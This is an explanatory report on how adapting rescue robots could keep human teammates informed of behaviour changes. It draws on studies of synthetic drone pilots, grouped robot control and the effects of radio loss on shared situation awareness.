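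A robot could probably apply Solomon and colleagues' main result in speech, by describing the most informative situation instead of showing it. For the robot that has learned to avoid wet plaster dust, that situation is a level floor, because people who have seen the robot avoid a slope will expect it to cross level ground. The table gives four possible messages and what a listener might expect after each. The times assume 0.3 seconds per word, and the expectations are untested guesses.

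| Message | Time to say | Dusty level floor (robot avoids it) | Clean slope (robot crosses it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Behaviour updated" | 0.6 seconds | No idea | No idea |
| "Avoiding dusty slope ahead" | 1.2 seconds | Crosses it | Perhaps avoids it |
| "Now avoiding wet dust, even on level floors" | 2.4 seconds | Avoids it | Probably crosses it |
| The same, plus "Clean slopes are fine" | 3.6 seconds | Avoids it | Crosses it |

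A robot would need a saved copy of its old policy to find situations where its behaviour has changed. It could run both policies on photographs it had already taken of floors and look for differences. It may have no label for what it has learned, because its network works from camera images rather than a category such as "wet dust". It could send the operator a photograph of a level floor that it would now avoid, but the medic has no time to look at a screen and would need somebody to put the change into words. A language model could write the description, but a plausible wrong description would be worse than a photograph.

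Narayan's use of wrong examples suggests another quick way to show a change. After an update, an operator's most likely mistake is to expect the old behaviour, so the map could show the old route crossed out beside the new one, which the operator could take in at a glance. None of these studies tested short statements of what changed or crossed-out routes during a fast mission.

### Holding, grouping and reversing updates

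A team can also control when a robot's behaviour changes. Most of the options have little direct evidence behind them.

| Option | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Hold updates for a pause | Robots that learn between parts of a task | Whether teammates stay better informed |
| Group several updates | Robots that learn once, after all the teaching | The best size for a group during a mission |
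| Reject an update before using it | People choosing after a demonstration (Solomon and colleagues) | Choosing from a short message |
| Return to the old behaviour for risky cases | Language models doing this automatically (Sheng and Lu) | Robots doing it in a human team |

Holding an update until a set point lets people know when to expect a change. If the robot changes only in doorways, a searcher following it through a room can rely on what it did at the start of that room. At one room a minute, an update would wait 30 seconds on average, and the robot would keep using the worse policy until then. After a slip, that could be too long. Dallas and colleagues describe a compromise in which a robot adjusts its grip immediately but updates its route map at the end of the day. The rescue robot could similarly adjust its footing immediately but wait until the next doorway to apply new route preferences,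 since teammates plan around its routes much more than its footing.

Longer pauses, such as a battery change, leave time to explain a change in more than a sentence. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), people could view an AI teammate's policy as a decision tree after each round of work and edit it themselves. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) uses a conversation after the task to compare the person's and the AI's assumptions, but leaves updating the AI's policy from that conversation to future work. Either method could help a rescue team between buildings, but would take too long between rooms.

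Grouping updates reduces the number of changes people have to learn. If ten small updates take effect at two pauses, the operator needs two messages, and updates that cancel each other out need no mention. The combined change is also larger, and Biswas and colleagues' results suggest that people are more likely to revise their expectations after a bigger surprise. But Dallas and colleagues found that people had trouble judging what a robot knew when it learned everything in one batch at the end. A group that mixes new routes, new speeds and a new way of entering rooms would also need a long message, so it seems better to group updates that have the same visible effect.

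Reversing an update is attractive because people already know the old behaviour. In the example with 100 floors, a robot would succeed on 98 if it used its old policy on exactly the eight floors that only that policy can cross, but it would have to know which eight. Sheng and Lu used promising warning signs to pick out the riskiest tenth of questions, and sent those back to the old language model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because going back also lost answers that the new model had got right. They chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a real system would probably do worse.

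Reverting completely to the old policy is easier, but the robot slipped on wet dust under that policy. Reverting makes most sense when an update has caused a new kind of failure and the old behaviour was merely slow. It also changes the robot's behaviour again. If the medic has spent ten minutes learning that the robot keeps out of dusty corridors and has put a stretcher in one, the robot needs to announce that it is going back to its old routes before it uses them.

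## Keeping every team member informed, not only the operator

A robot can report to its operator that it is returning to its old routes and still run into the medic's stretcher, because the medic can't see the operator's screen. People near the robot can also get hurt. Suppose the searcher is kneeling beside a ramp that the robot has already driven straight up twice. The operator, who is outside, reads that the robot now avoids slopes and understands why. A minute later, the robot turns away at the foot of the ramp and hits the searcher's leg.

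The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Endsley's definition of a team's situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. By that standard, if the searcher is the one who has to move, the searcher needs to know about the slopes, even if the operator already does.

The operator's colleagues may also have less attention to spare than the operator does. In a study of vehicle crews, Stevenson found that automation significantly reduced the driver's workload but did not change the lookout's, which was higher overall.

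### Shared and distributed awareness

Shared awareness is the information that several team members all need to know. If the medic and the searcher are about to carry a stretcher down the east corridor, both need to know that a robot is coming. If only one knows, that person will stop while the other keeps walking.

Distributed awareness is what team members know between them. The operator may know that the robot slipped on dust, while the searcher knows that the same dust covers the next two rooms and the leader knows that somebody has heard tapping on the floor above. The team can work well this way as long as each fact reaches whoever has to act on it.

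Sharing everything with the whole team would take too much time. If three robots each change every two minutes, reading full reports would take a quarter of everyone's time, including the medic's.

Relying on people to pass on news takes less time but fails more often. Suppose the operator notices a change in time in 80 percent of cases, realises that it affects the medic in 80 percent of those, and then gets through by radio in 90 percent of the cases that remain. The news reaches the medic 58 percent of the time. If the robot warns the medic directly, only the radio can fail, so the news arrives 90 percent of the time. But the robot then needs a good estimate of where the medic is, and that estimate may be wrong.

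### What each rescuer needs after one change

The table shows what the four rescuers need when the robot starts avoiding slopes. The times are rough guesses for this building.

| Teammate | What they need to know | How soon | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, two metres from the robot | It is about to turn towards them | Before it turns | The robot stops, flashes a light on that side and sounds a tone |
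| Medic | It will come through the east corridor | At least 20 seconds before it enters | Spoken radio message |
| Operator | It has avoided slopes over 15 degrees since 10:20, because it slipped | Within a minute, and before giving it another order | A line beside the robot on the map |
| Leader | It will reach the north stairwell at 10:31, four minutes late | Before assigning anyone who depends on it | A new time in the schedule |

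Two people need to know about a robot's adaptation before the operator does. The operator needs the fullest explanation, but less urgently than the searcher needs a light.

Speech alone would be a poor warning for the searcher. At half a metre per second, the robot covers two metres in four seconds. A four-word warning takes 1.2 seconds to say and perhaps another second to react to, which leaves a kneeling person less than two seconds to get out of the way. If the robot stops before it turns, the searcher has the length of the pause to move.

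None of the four messages would be much use to the other people listed in the table. "Avoiding slopes over 15 degrees" is accurate, but the medic would have to know where the ramps are to work out that this limit affects the corridor.

### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Researchers in Arizona have studied how people and a machine share information in three-member crews that fly a simulated drone. The crews photograph targets and communicate only by text chat. For each target, the navigator sends the pilot the details, the pilot and the photographer agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture was good. Each member sees only part of the information the crew needs, so awareness has to be spread across all three.

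*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) compared 30 crews over five missions of up to 40 minutes. The pilot was a computer program built to imitate human thinking in some crews, a novice in others, and in the rest a trained experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments.

| Average | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
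|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

Crews with the experimenter did best on all four measures. Crews with the software pilot were less efficient at each target than crews with a novice, but the two groups did not differ significantly in mission scores or teamwork ratings.

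The crews with the software pilot requested information more often than they volunteered it. This would be a serious weakness in a team whose robots adapt, because people can't ask about a change they don't suspect. The medic might ask whether a robot is coming, but has no reason to ask whether one has started avoiding slopes.

The software had averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, more than the novices scored, but it averaged only 608 with people. Technical faults may explain part of the drop, since in four missions the program did not respond even to clear messages. But Cooke and her colleagues had predicted that it would do better independently than as a teammate. A rescue robot that performs well in tests with scripted partners could also do worse with human teammates.

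The results don't show how much of the experimenter's advantage came from communication, because the experimenter also flew better than the novices. The script is still encouraging, because if a fixed routine for exchanging information helped, a robot might not need a deep understanding of its teammates to keep them informed. It could start with a list of who needs to know about each kind of change.

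People's expectations also affect how they treat a machine. In an earlier experiment that Cooke and colleagues describe, every pilot was human, but the researchers told half of the crews that theirs was synthetic. The navigators and photographers in those crews gave the pilot more suggestions, liked the pilot more and reported less workload in the later missions.

### How the crews coped with surprises

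The researchers also introduced unexpected events, such as targets that were not in the original plan, and measured situation awareness by whether the crew dealt with them. This fits *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), which defines it as getting the right information from the right person in time to overcome an unexpected event. However, this measures the crew's actions rather than each person's knowledge, and a crew could understand a problem perfectly but run out of time to deal with it.

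Crews with the experimenter overcame more of these events than the others. Grimm, Demit and colleagues, in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, looked for an explanation in how much each crew reorganised itself when conditions changed. They used entropy, which rises as a system spreads its time over more arrangements:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of time spent in each communication pattern. A crew that divides its time equally among four patterns scores 2. A crew that spends 85 percent of its time in one pattern and 5 percent in each of the other three scores about 0.85.

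When conditions changed, crews with the software pilot changed little in their communication, their use of the controls or the drone's flight. Crews with a novice changed their use of the controls and the flight more, but not their communication, and did no better. Crews with the experimenter changed all three.

A team that keeps exchanging the same messages when its rescue robot takes a new route resembles the novice crews. The comparison is only suggestive, because Grimm and colleagues observed that flexible crews coped better but did not establish that flexibility was the reason.

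A later experiment in the series tested failures more directly. An experimenter secretly played the synthetic pilot for 22 crews, each of which flew ten missions. Sometimes a display failed, and the pilot had to get the drone's speed and altitude from the photographer, for example. At other times the pilot misbehaved, for instance by flying on before the photographer took the picture.

Over the missions, crews overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot failures. The failures varied in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that practice helped only with the display failures. A plausible explanation is that a blank display is obvious to the person using it, whereas the navigator may see nothing wrong when the pilot flies on too soon. An adapting robot is more like that pilot, since its behaviour can look normal to everyone except the person it inconveniences.

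The most successful crews volunteered about 2.0 messages a minute while the pilot was failing, up from 1.2 in normal flight. The least successful crews went from 0.9 to 1.5, and volunteered hardly more when the pilot failed than when a display failed. The successful crews also requested more information during the pilot's failures. Lematta found that high-performing crews had more unique interactions, such as messages with new content or between a new combination of sender and recipient.

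Some of this pattern was bound to appear because the researchers ranked the crews partly by how many failures they overcame, and overcoming a failure required someone to send the right message. However, the total number of messages did not differ clearly between the groups, so the successful crews did not do better simply by talking more.

### Directing a group instead of single robots

A team can also reduce how much there is to know. In *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues had 22 people at the US Military Academy move four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation. The robots had to stop at each of three lines that crossed the field.

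In one version, people placed a waypoint for every robot at every line, 12 in all. In the other, they placed one waypoint per line before the robots set off, and the robots kept formation by themselves. Everyone tried both versions, in an order that varied by person. Every 30 seconds, a researcher asked a yes-or-no question aloud, such as whether the robots could crash into each other.

| Average | Robots directed separately | Robots directed as a group |
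|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Formation score, out of 12 | 9.45 | 12 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Time to finish | 4.05 minutes | 4.32 minutes |

People were significantly more aware when they directed the robots as a group (p = 0.02), although workload and time did not differ significantly. The software kept the robots in formation, so the perfect formation score doesn't measure people's skill. When people had to keep the robots in formation themselves, only six of the 22 did so at all three lines without a collision or near miss.

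The gain in awareness was small. A four-minute mission has room for about eight questions, so the difference comes to less than half a question per person. The grouping may not have caused the gain, because people planned the group version in different software and finished planning before the robots moved, so they probably had less to do when the questions came. The questions also covered fairly stable facts, such as the number of robots, and not whether a robot had changed its behaviour.

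The lines may be the most useful idea for the rescue team. At each one, the operator reported the robots' movements to a superior by radio and waited for permission to continue. Because both people had the same lines in mind, the operator could say where the robots were in a few words. Rescuers could use stair landings in the same way. Stopping at three landings would cause little delay, but stopping at every doorway would bring back the queue of approvals. Aldridge and colleagues didn't test whether the reports worked, because a researcher played the superior and they measured only the operator's awareness.

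### A larger team in simulation

The US Army Research Laboratory tested a larger mixed formation in a study dated 30 September 2026. Thirteen soldiers took part in a two-week simulation with a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an advanced aircraft and a shared set of smaller launched systems. People controlled the opposing force. Military Times reports that the soldiers' formation adapted rapidly and coordinated effectively, and that the soldiers' ratings of their workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

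That account gives results for workload and coordination but none for situation awareness. Stable workload is weak evidence that everybody stayed informed, because people who miss a change may feel less busy. At West Point, awareness differed between the two versions although workload hardly did. The soldiers also had two weeks to get used to one another and to the machines, while rescuers may meet for the first time on the morning of the search.

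The same article describes another study by the laboratory, on autonomous reconnaissance. That study lists communications and shared understanding among the subjects that need more research. Both become more important when the radio link is weak or fails.

### How people's pictures drift apart

In August 2026, the laboratory demonstrated air and ground robots that share information through a live map labelled with what each thing is, according to ExecutiveGov. The Army intends this work partly for places without communications, but copies of a map on separate devices stay in sync only while those devices can exchange updates.

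Suppose each rescue robot makes a change that matters to somebody once every ten minutes on average, at random times. If a rescuer loses contact for t minutes, the chance that what they know about one robot is still current is

e^(−t/10)

| Time without contact | One robot still as expected | All three still as expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 82% | 55% |
| 5 minutes | 61% | 22% |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 5% |

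People also lose contact at different times, so their information about a robot is out of date in different ways. The leader may have last received an update from the robot at 10:16 and expect it to climb to the third floor. The operator received one at 10:21 and knows that it avoids slopes. The searcher has no screen but has just watched it turn back at a flat, dusty room. This is the newest information, but nobody outside thinks to ask for it. If the leader then sends the searcher to the second floor and leaves the third to the robot, nobody searches the third floor.

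The leader and the operator may each feel certain that their information is current, because an old map looks the same as a new one. Showing the age of the information would help, and so would numbering each robot's changes. A line such as "Robot 2, change 4, heard 10:16" is quick to read. If the leader has change 4 and the operator has change 5, they can find the mismatch in one short exchange without comparing everything they know. This would still need testing with real teams, and it wouldn't reveal a change that neither of them had received.

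### Knowing that the message arrived

Shared awareness often requires people to know whether their teammates have received the same information. For example, a robot can safely enter a corridor only if a medic has heard the warning, and a failing radio makes that hard to confirm.

Suppose the radio loses 30 percent of messages in each direction. The robot sends its warning three times, and the medic's device acknowledges every copy it receives. The chance that at least one copy arrives is

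1 − 0.3³ = 97 percent

But for the robot to receive a confirmation, a warning and its acknowledgement must both get through, which happens 49 percent of the time on each attempt:

1 − 0.51³ = 87 percent

The robot therefore has no confirmation in 13 percent of cases, and in about four-fifths of those the warning did arrive. If the robot stops whenever it has no confirmation, most of its stops will be unnecessary. That is probably acceptable, since a stop takes seconds and a collision could injure somebody.

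The calculation assumes that each message fails independently, but behind a thick concrete wall all three copies would probably fail together. An acknowledgement from the medic's device also doesn't show that the medic was listening. A spoken "clear" or a button press is better evidence, though a medic with both hands on a wound can't press a button.

### What can wait, and what needs a local signal

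A robot out of contact can still change its behaviour, so the team should decide in advance which changes it may make. The table applies when the robot cannot reach anyone by radio.

| Change | What the robot does | Who finds out, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping to a lower floor from which it can't climb back | Stays where it is | The operator, who can approve the drop once the link returns |
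| Swapping rooms with another robot | Keeps its own room | The leader, who can object once the link returns |
| Turning towards somebody close by | Stops and gives a light and a tone before moving | That person, immediately |
| Entering the medic's corridor | Stops at the entrance and signals there | The medic, before the robot goes in |
| Avoiding slopes over 15 degrees | Makes the change | The operator and the leader, once the link returns |

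The room swap would normally go ahead unless the leader objected within 30 seconds. Without a link, the leader's silence doesn't signal agreement because nobody has heard the proposal, so the robot should not start the countdown until it has confirmation that its message arrived.

News of a change that affects only the schedule can wait, although the leader may meanwhile send people to meet a robot that is four minutes late. If a change could injure somebody, the robot itself has to warn people immediately, since its lights and speaker work without the radio. Its motion can also help, but only for people who are watching.

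Local signals have a short range. To give the medic 20 seconds' warning without stopping, a robot moving at half a metre per second would have to start signalling ten metres away, perhaps on the far side of two walls. This is why the robot in the table stops at the entrance. The medic may still not hear a tone over a concrete saw, or may not be able to tell where it comes from. The robot should therefore enter slowly and stop for anything in its way, even after signalling.

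When the link returns, people may miss an important message if the robot replays every one it has stored. If it adapted six times while out of contact, they need to know how it behaves now and where it is going. The robot should send warnings first, then current routes and arrival times, and leave the history in the log.

The team can also agree on what a robot does when it has been out of contact for a while. For example, it might use only its rehearsed plays after two minutes without a link, so the leader knows the few things it could be doing. But the robot then stops learning deep inside the building, where conditions may differ most from those it was designed for. If none of its plays suits those conditions, it should stop somewhere that leaves room for a stretcher to pass.
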